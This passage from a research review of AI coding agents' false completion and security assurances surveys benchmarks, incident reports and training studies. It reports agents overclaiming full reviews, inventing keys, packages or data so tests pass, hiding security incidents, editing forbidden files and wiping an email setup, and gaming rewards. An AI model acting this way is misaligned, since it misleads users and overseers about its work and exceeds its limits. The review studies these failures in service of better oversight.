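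Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three tasks that involved code, including the security audit and the Terraform review, because of its security safeguards. Refusing doesn't give the user false assurance, but it leaves the code unreviewed. Gemini's row covers only the proofs and the backlog, the tasks with the most files, so it can't be compared fairly with the other rows.

### What the unopened files cost

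Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. If these rates held for the earlier example of 100 configurations, 40 of them flawed, a clean report would be right 82% of the time from an agent that opened every file and 72% of the time from one that falsely claimed a full review.

Whether an agent reported a defect depended much more on what it had read than on whether it falsely claimed a complete review. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen every line needed to identify them, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of defects, even more than those that made the false claim, partly because many of their runs were on the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But a false claim leaves the user with no reason to have someone read the missing files, which they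 could do if they knew about the gap.

Some agents can give parts of a job to subagents, which work in separate sessions and send back their findings. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
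|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, which is right for incomplete reviews. But a user who receives a report doesn't know whether the review was complete, and the overall chance that the report is misleading was about a third lower with subagents. The higher share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews may also reflect which reviews were still incomplete after most had improved.

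Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. They also made the collections of files large and interconnected, because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones. The rates come from long, tedious reviews and are probably too high for short ones.

### Reports from ordinary programming work

Yang and colleagues sampled everyday reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that developers chose to log publicly. They drew sessions at random, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the record of the work. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim they call unfaithful, meaning that it is false or that the record doesn't support it. Some claims remained unresolved, so the true share may be higher. The reports concern software in general, not security.

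The unfaithful claims were concentrated in some reports. The published results imply that reports averaged about six claims and that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful. If the unfaithful claims had been spread at random, nearly three quarters of the reports would have had at least one. Instead, 273 reports had none and 57 had three or more. Finding one unfaithful claim is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the report.

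To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit two categories, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent said that a new limit would let the user see all high-severity findings, but the search page still requested only 100 | Which results, under which conditions, the work has established |
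| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reduced a code checker's output to a line saying that it had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean" | The full output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it | Whether any test rules out the other causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said that its fix was part of a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed | Which version contains the work |

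In most of the overstated successes, the agent had edited a file or passed a test, then claimed a result that the edit or test didn't establish. A user who only confirms that the agent did some work will miss these overstatements. The shares may not hold for all unfaithful claims, because the set includes only those that users noticed.

Correcting the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 messages and 5.57 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. These figures overstate the effect of the false report alone because they include software repairs that would have been needed even if the report had been honest. They also leave out the time users spent before they noticed anything wrong.

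*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered many more sessions, 20,574, but counted only problems that made a developer object. It found 16,118 such episodes, and an agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of them. That figure is a share of the episodes, not of all sessions. The study isn't independent of Yang and colleagues' study, because its data include SWE-chat and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from its episodes.

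Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting grew as a share of the episodes Tang and colleagues found. Problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message over the same period, so misreporting may not have become more common. The growth in its share wasn't statistically significant within editor sessions or within command-line sessions. Misreporting makes up more of the problems in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), and most command-line sessions came late in the period, which may explain part of the trend.

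### Checking reports automatically

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and check each one against the transcript, guided by the four categories above. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly drawn reports.

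| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The 93.06% is therefore due in large part to faithful claims, which are easier to recognize because they are four times as common. For a user worried about false assurances, recall on unfaithful claims matters more, and FaithDetector missed about one in eight of them. About 97% of the claims it did not flag were faithful, compared with 80% of all claims.

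In one report, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down. The page actually had a "Load more" button, an error that the detector flagged and the plain question missed. In another report, the detector wrongly flagged an agent's statement that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim, since the command normally creates that file.

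The detector's measured recall may be too high. A claim that nobody extracted from a report counts as neither caught nor missed, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share the detector's errors. They recommend the detector as an aid to reviewers and warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

### What reports leave out

An agent's report can be entirely true and still omit what the user most needs to know. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions on 37 general programming tasks. A model used the full record of each task to write questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A second model answered 52.0% of the questions correctly from the agent's reports alone, and 92.7% when it then used the full record.

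The difference remained even when the work succeeded. In 30 tasks where the final repair passed hidden tests, the reader scored 57.1% using the reports and 91.9% using the record. In one task on Django, a tool for building websites, the agent identified a risk that some sites would show a server error after a user changed their password and then visited from another device. Its reports didn't explain this risk, so nobody reading them could have decided whether it was acceptable.

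Some of the missing information is trivial, such as the name of a temporary test script. But when Xu and colleagues kept only the questions that two models had independently judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, the gap was still 36.1 points. The most common problem was that a report mentioned something without enough detail. A report might say "I tested the login", for example, without giving the accounts, inputs and results. Adding another bare mention made no detectable difference to the score, while adding the supporting evidence raised it by about 19 points.

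The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. A user can therefore recover much of what a report omits by asking which attempts failed, which files the agent skipped and what it left untested, though it is harder to know that the report omitted something.

An agent may omit a security incident from its final report. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, planted a file that Python could load in place of one of its own components, so that untrusted code might run while an agent did an unrelated task. The code ran in 62 trials, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although a file monitor outside its environment had recorded the code running 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials.

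Most of the agents that didn't report the danger had noticed it. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent wrote about the danger at some point in its work, so at least 33 agents noticed a risk and left it out of their report. To verify a claim such as "the file was never executed", a checker needs a log that the agent can't edit, because the agent may not have seen the code run.

### Admissions of unfinished work

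Agents' admissions of partial work or failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build new AI agents or try to improve existing ones, then compared 61 of their final reports with the record of the work. The record contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

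One of the nine came from Qwen3.6, which had built an agent to research topics on the web. The model reported that the agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to its source. One round earlier, a judge had given both test cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. In another of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The false statement in a report that claims completion can therefore be something other than the claim of success.

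If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, the chance that all nine would be among the claims of completion would have been below 2%. But 21 admissions is a small sample, and by the rule of three the true rate of contradicted admissions could be as high as 14%. An admission is also harder to contradict because it claims less. A user can still sensibly accept "I did not finish the access rules" without much checking and spend the time checking the parts the agent says are done. OverclaimBench adds that the unfinished parts need a new review, since the agents that admitted gaps missed most of the planted defects.

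### What developers publish

AI developers also measure false reports of completion and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent's false claim can then reach the user as though the main agent had checked it.

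Nobody asked the agents in OverclaimBench to say anything untrue, so these scores don't measure whether a model will lie when told to. Anthropic reports that problem in Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as less honest under pressure than its recent models because the model more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI looks for in coding work. The card charts how often such behaviours occurred in real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The longest bar, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, is 0.00251, so the most frequent behaviour occurred in about one task in 400. OpenAI calls the absolute number low, though higher than for earlier models.

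In OverclaimBench, by contrast, the three GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed a full review in 106 of 300 runs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's figures are shares of all coding tasks, many of which were probably short enough for the agent to finish, while Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews and checked every file. As with False Trust, a rate per task can be tiny even if many of the claims users rely on are false. Developers could help users more by reporting the share of completion claims that were false, separately for short and long tasks.

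## Why assurances fail in open-ended operational work

"Make sure our database is secure" is an example of an open-ended operational task. Nobody has listed everything that must be true for the database to be secure, and no test shows that the work is finished. The database is live, other people keep changing it, and the agent sees only some of the accounts and machines involved. Other examples are replacing a leaked key, locking down a server after a break-in, and setting up a cloud account. These tasks differ from a question like "Which port does a PostgreSQL database use by default?", which has one answer, 5432, that anyone can look up.

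A model whose confidence is well calibrated on quiz questions can still give false assurances about open-ended operational work, because quizzes leave out most of what causes those assurances.

### Unlimited scope

The more flaws a system has, the less likely an assurance about the whole system is to be true, even if the agent examines every part equally well.

Suppose that systems of a certain kind have three flaws on average. An agent misses each flaw with probability 0.3 and fixes all the flaws it finds, so it leaves an average of 0.9 per system. If the number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of unrelated events, the number of missed flaws does too. The chance that none remains is then

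$$P(\text{no flaw remains}) = e^{-3 \times 0.3} = e^{-0.9} \approx 41\%$$

Suppose an agent catches 70% of the flaws in systems that have three flaws on average. If it ends every job with "the system is now secure", 59% of those assurances are false. In general, if the number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ and the agent misses each one independently with probability $m$, the chance that the assurance is true is $e^{-\lambda m}$.

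| Average number of flaws | Agent misses 30% | Agent misses 10% | Agent misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 41% | 74% | 97% |
| 10 | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 5% | 74% |

The calculation assumes that flaws arise independently, that the agent is equally likely to miss each one regardless of which others it misses, and that every repair works without adding a new flaw. If a fifth of the repairs fail, the figure drops from 41% to 27%. If the agent instead finds every flaw in 70% of systems and none in the rest, the figure rises from 41% to 71%.

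A long list of fixes can also mislead. Suppose half of all systems have an average of one flaw, the other half have an average of ten, and the agent misses 30% of flaws, as before. If the agent finds nothing, the system is almost certainly from the first group, and the chance that it has no flaws is 74%. If the agent finds and fixes seven flaws, the system is almost certainly from the second group, and the chance that none remains is only 5%. The user may well find the second report more reassuring because it describes more work.

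### State the agent cannot see

An agent sees a system through tools that may show only one machine, one account or a local copy. Its evidence can look complete even when its claim is about something outside that view.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and chat channels, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and had a Proton email account.

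A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, without revealing the password itself. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested some partial solutions. When the researcher kept insisting, Ash found that it could reset its entire email setup. It called this the "nuclear" option and asked for confirmation, which the researcher gave twice. Ash then wrote "Email account RESET completed" and claimed that the secret had been deleted.

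The reset removed the email setup from Ash's machine but left the email itself on Proton's servers, where Ash's owner found it through Proton's website. The secret was as easy to read as before, but Ash had lost access to its mail, and its owner had to set it up again by hand.

Ash had some evidence for its claim, since the reset had run and the email was no longer visible from its machine. But the reset had also removed the program Ash used to read the mailbox, which made it harder for Ash to notice that the email had not been deleted. Logging in to Proton's website and searching for the message would have shown whether it was gone. An accurate report would have said that Ash had removed the mail program from its machine and that the email was still on the server.

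An agent can also overlook things that its tools do show. A researcher asked Jarvis, another agent in the study, for all the emails from a 12-hour period, and it listed six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, it returned 18. If it had been checking the emails for leaked passwords and had reported finding none, that assurance would have been based on only a third of them.

The case of Ash shows that an agent can mistake removing its own access to a secret for deleting the secret. It does not show how common this mistake is, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for individual failures and did not try to estimate how often they occur. The software that ran the agents was also at an early stage and often broke down.

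### A nearby check in place of the real one

The check that would settle a claim may be slow or impossible, while an easier check usually gives the same result. An agent can run the easier check and report as though it had run the other. For example, it can rerun the original exploit on a patched program, without looking for the cause of the vulnerability, and report that the vulnerability is fixed.

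*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes several incomplete checks used with agents that install software and prepare it to run. One such agent, Repo2Run, counts a project as ready when a testing tool can list its tests, without running any of them. The developers of SetupX, a similar agent, found that 90% of projects passed a check that reads the code for missing components, but only 38% passed when the components had to load. In DeployBench, a set of installation tasks, 102 of 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped after a check that didn't fully test what the user needed. These results concern software in general, not security.

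Matter also ran an experiment that does involve security. It added a test to nonebot2, an existing software project, that compared the signature on an incoming message with a value calculated from a secret key. The key wasn't in the project. SetupX's agent searched for it, tried to guess it and finally made one up. It wrote a replacement package that supplied the invented key and changed the signature in the test to match, so the test passed. If the agent had reported that the signature test passed, the report would have been true, but it wouldn't have shown whether the real system rejects forged messages.

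The earlier incident from Al Hasan and Biswas, in which an agent falsely claimed to have undone an edit to a configuration file, may be another example. In September 2025, a developer was using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live application on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs programs on Cloudflare's network. Against the developer's instructions, the agent edited `wrangler.toml`, the configuration file that tells Cloudflare how to run the application, and the application then failed to start.

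The agent said it had undone the edit, citing as evidence that `git diff`, a command that lists changes to a project, showed none. It had also added a component for Amazon's storage service without checking whether it would run on Cloudflare Workers. The agent said the work was complete and pushed the code before the developer had verified it. The live application crashed, and the developer had to urgently restore an earlier version. The developer reported losing several hours and no longer trusting the tool.

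The agent's claim was false, but the complaint doesn't show whether the agent made up the result of `git diff` or ran the command and misunderstood the output. Only the transcript could show which happened. By default, `git diff` leaves out committed changes, meaning those already saved to the project's history. If the agent had committed its edit before running the command, the output would have been empty even though the edit was still in the file. In that case, the agent should have compared the file with the version from before the session.

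### State that changes after the check

Even a true assurance can go out of date. Suppose a team makes 50 changes a month to its cloud account, and each has a 1% chance of exposing a particular storage bucket. If an agent correctly reports that the bucket is private, the chance that none of the next month's changes exposes it is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

The agent itself may rely on old information. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, an agent read eight-day-old project notes without checking the live website's code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to build features the site already had. It later wrote that it would have broken the site and "would have done it confidently". That was a false alarm, but outdated notes saying a server is closed to the public could just as easily lead to a false assurance.

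### Claims relayed from other agents

When several agents share a job, one of them often writes the final report from what the others say they did. It may never see the evidence for their claims, and its summary can leave out any doubts. Smyth and colleagues noted that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims unchecked in this way.

Ash's false claim seems to have spread in a similar way. The day after the reset, Ash posted an account of it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under the message "Nuclear options work". Shapira and colleagues later heard that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information" without authorization. The other agent repeated the deletion as fact, although the email was still in the mailbox, and left out that the researcher had asked Ash to delete it.

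Having another agent review the work doesn't always solve the problem, because the reviewer may believe what the first agent wrote. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that reviewing agents were sometimes convinced by write-ups of work that hadn't succeeded. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review less critical. These observations come from Greenblatt's own work, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he gives no rates for them in the essay.

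### Why 547 complaints do not give a rate

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues (users' public reports of software problems) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on which ones described safety failures, leaving 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 of these. They labelled 86 as deception, 53 as fabrication and 50 as false assurance, defined as presenting a flawed, unsafe or unverified solution in a highly authoritative tone.

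An incident can have several labels, so the three figures may cover fewer than 189 distinct incidents. The counts also depend on how incidents are classified. A separate coding of what the agents did lists 60 fabrications during bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the whole main classification.

None of these figures measures how often agents give false assurances. Fifty is 9% of the 547 confirmed failures, and those failures are 3% of the 16,586 complaints. Calculating a rate would require the total number of assurances the agents gave, including those nobody complained about.

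Users also can't report a false assurance they haven't discovered, such as a claim that a bucket is private when it isn't. On the other hand, people seldom mention it when an agent's report was accurate. The filtering may have removed real failures that were described in too little detail, and most of the remaining incidents come from a few popular tools, including Claude Code.

More than 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas say this shows where reported failures are concentrated, not the risk per task. They still conclude that letting agents change a system makes a failure significantly more likely. That is plausible, but the complaints alone can't show it, because developers may use agents for bug fixing more than for other work.

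The incidents are better evidence of what can go wrong than of why. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 122 of them at least partly to "reward exploitation", such as making an error message disappear by disabling the code that produced it. They inferred this from the complaints, usually without a transcript, and had no access to the models' training, so they couldn't show that training had rewarded these shortcuts.

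### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can't tell a true "I fixed it" from a false one, the two score equally well, and both may score better than an honest "I could not fix it". The model could then learn to claim success whether or not it has succeeded.

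OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives two possible explanations for misleading behaviour in its models, such as o3, an earlier reasoning model that sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. Models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward, and they may also pick up some deception from the text they first learn from. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its account deserves some weight, but the card describes no experiment that separates the two causes.

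*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested the mechanism directly on small models. In one task, a model had to decide whether a program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the program failed, and it earned a reward of $r$ if a checker confirmed the failure, which happened with probability $p$. If it answered "correct", it earned $b$ without any check. On a buggy program, "correct" was therefore a bluff that always earned $b$, while an honest attempt earned $pr$ on average.

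The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. It should therefore favor bluffs over honest attempts if $b > pr$, where $b$ is the reward for an unchecked "correct", $p$ is the chance that an honest attempt finds a valid failing input, and $r$ is the reward for finding one. One of the code models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so with $r = 1$, this simple rule predicts that it will learn to bluff if $b$ is more than about 0.735.

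The results mostly followed this rule in seven set-ups covering logic problems, code and school mathematics. Every run with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model honest on more than 20% of the problems where bluffing was possible. In six of the seven set-ups, runs with $pr$ far enough below $b$ ended at 20% or less. Some runs with $pr$ slightly below $b$ recovered because the models got better at finding valid evidence before bluffing took over.

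Rewarding warnings too generously caused false alarms instead. When $pr$ was three times $b$, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. That fits the earlier point that penalizing only refuted assurances favours models that warn about everything.

Bottman and Oblomkov show that rewarding a model for unchecked assurances can teach it to give false ones. However, they designed the reward to do this, and their models had at most about four billion parameters. Their study does not establish how often the training of commercial models creates the same incentive.

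Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a much larger model. They took early and late versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained copies of each on made-up documents about what the grader rewards. Some documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while others said the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it could either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

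| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. This doesn't necessarily mean that training made it less honest overall. Before the researchers added the documents, the late version broke the promise in close to 87% of runs, but the early version also broke it in well over 40%. Neither version was the o3 that OpenAI released, and the task wasn't about security.

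OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks it couldn't fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In coding tests with a similar obstacle, it gave deceptive answers 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. The improvement fits the explanation that rewards affect whether models admit failure, but GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways.

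Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that a similar process affects newer models. It describes agents that skip the harder parts of long tasks but say they have finished, a pattern it calls "apparent-success-seeking". In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the essay's tone but not to its particular claims.

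The essay's explanation is more speculative than its observations. Greenblatt expects the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check, but says it is often unclear whether an example shows misaligned behaviour or a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, so it might also have learned to avoid being cut off. The two models Greenblatt mainly used are now several releases old.

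### Could it be simple error?

Many false assurances can be explained without appealing to rewards. Ash could have confused a local email program with the server because it misunderstood how email works, as people sometimes do. The Cloudflare agent may have misread an empty list of changes. An agent that forgets it skipped a file two hours earlier will not mention the skipped file in its report.

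Agents' false reports seem to claim success more often than failure, but simple error could produce this pattern even if agents had no preference for good news. An agent that wrongly thinks a repair has failed usually keeps working and discovers its mistake, whereas one that wrongly thinks the repair has worked stops and writes its report. False claims of success would therefore outnumber false claims of failure.

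Tasks where the agent has clear evidence of failure provide a better test. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, irrelevant files and documents that didn't exist. The tasks covered fields such as medicine and law, so the results concern reporting in general, not security. Nobody asked the agents to lie or pressured them to succeed.

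When the tools for reading files were broken, Kimi K2 gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 did this least often, in 27.5% of cases. In other tasks, some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. These agents had probably detected that the download failed, since they wrote a replacement.

Guo and colleagues show that simple error isn't the whole explanation, but they didn't compare the same models before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that training rewards are the cause. Agents also hid problems more often when they had to answer in a strict format, such as a single multiple-choice letter, which leaves no obvious place to say that a file wouldn't open.

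Agents may also overstate success because their instructions pressure them to. In one *DecepEval* (2026) case study, a security procedure required independent verification before an agent could mark a revocation as complete, but an added instruction urged the agent to proceed and report success. In a coding task, another instruction warned that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty. The agent understood the defect in the code but still overstated how much of the repair it had finished. Ignorance of the defect therefore doesn't explain the overstatement, but an agent that gives in to an explicit threat may be honest without one.

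Matter's experiments with unavailable software packages show how much working conditions can affect an agent's behavior without any change in training. SetupX's agent made up a replacement package in all 16 runs when it had no rule against doing so, and in 15 of 24 runs when its prompt included one. In a simpler agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, neither of the two models tested cheated in any of 16 runs. Adding the rule and the reporting option to Repo2Run worked only after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. Some false claims of success may come from systems that give an agent no good way to report failure.

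An agent's own explanation doesn't establish why it gave a false assurance. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard, then made up data so that the fix appeared to work. The agent said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". The made-up data are hard to explain as a simple mistake, but the agent could have made up the motive too.

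Bottman and Oblomkov have the clearest evidence that a trained model can give a wrong verdict even when it has the relevant information. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple formula that predicted the right answer from a model's internal activity on one of their logic tasks. The formula still worked after the model had learned to bluff. No comparable measurement exists for the security assurances of the large models that people use, so the share of failed assurances that comes from training rewards is unknown.

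## Training models to state calibrated confidence

If rewards can teach a model to claim success it hasn't had, other rewards might teach it to state its confidence accurately. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried this by making the reward depend partly on the confidence the model states as a number. They used open models with at most about eight billion parameters. The tasks were general questions, mathematics and programming, so the results concern correctness in general, not security.

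### A reward that includes the confidence

The usual training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 when an answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. If the model also states its confidence, a right answer still gets 1 whether that confidence is 55% or 99%, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any confidence, so this reward does not train the model to state calibrated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

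$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) uses the Brier score for a single answer as its penalty. The table shows a model's reward when its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
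| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

An answer with a chance $p$ of being right, given with stated confidence $q$, earns $p^2 - (q-p)^2$ on average. The model does best by stating $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

### Rewards that a model can game

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper, but a model that also chooses the answer can be perfectly calibrated by giving one that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and both its ECE and its accuracy were zero.

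The extra 1 for a right answer is meant to prevent this. It works only if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every level of stated confidence. Under the Brier score, a right answer loses at most 1 more than a wrong one with the same confidence, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes a right answer by $-\ln q$, which grows without limit as the stated confidence $q$ approaches zero. Damani and colleagues require a bounded rule because no fixed bonus can offset that penalty. With a bonus of 1 and the logarithmic score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns about −0.07 on average, even if the model states exactly 60%, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

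Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly with the Brier penalty, but with the logarithmic penalty it gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got none right. On ordinary questions, however, accuracy was only slightly lower with the logarithmic penalty than with the Brier penalty.

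It can happen on ordinary questions, though. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which combinations of rewards for right and wrong answers can be gamed, then trained small models with combinations that can be gamed and combinations that can't. One of the rewards that can be gamed doubles RLCR's penalty. The score is still bounded, but a bonus of 1 is no longer large enough to offset the penalty, so any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right earns less than a deliberate mistake. The table gives a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about a set of text passages, some of which the researchers had removed.

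| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it was least likely to get right. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but barely reduced it on an easier set. A low ECE wouldn't reveal these losses, so anyone who trains a model this way also needs to report accuracy on hard cases.

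Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. This could suit security, where a false assurance usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. For a stated confidence of $q$, one of these rewards gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 60%, stating 80% instead lowers the expected reward by about 0.08, while stating 40% lowers it by about 0.04. Under RLCR's reward, either error lowers it by 0.04. In most of the experiments, models trained with such rewards were less overconfident. But on the difficult mathematics problems, this reward lowered accuracy on the easiest group from 53% to 33%. In theory it gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, but training may not find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

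### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then its confidence in that answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

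| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness alone was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. On the unfamiliar sets, it was wrong on 46% and had an ECE of 0.46. Its ECE matched its error rate because it stated a confidence near 100% for almost every answer. This made it look well calibrated on one unfamiliar set, where it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

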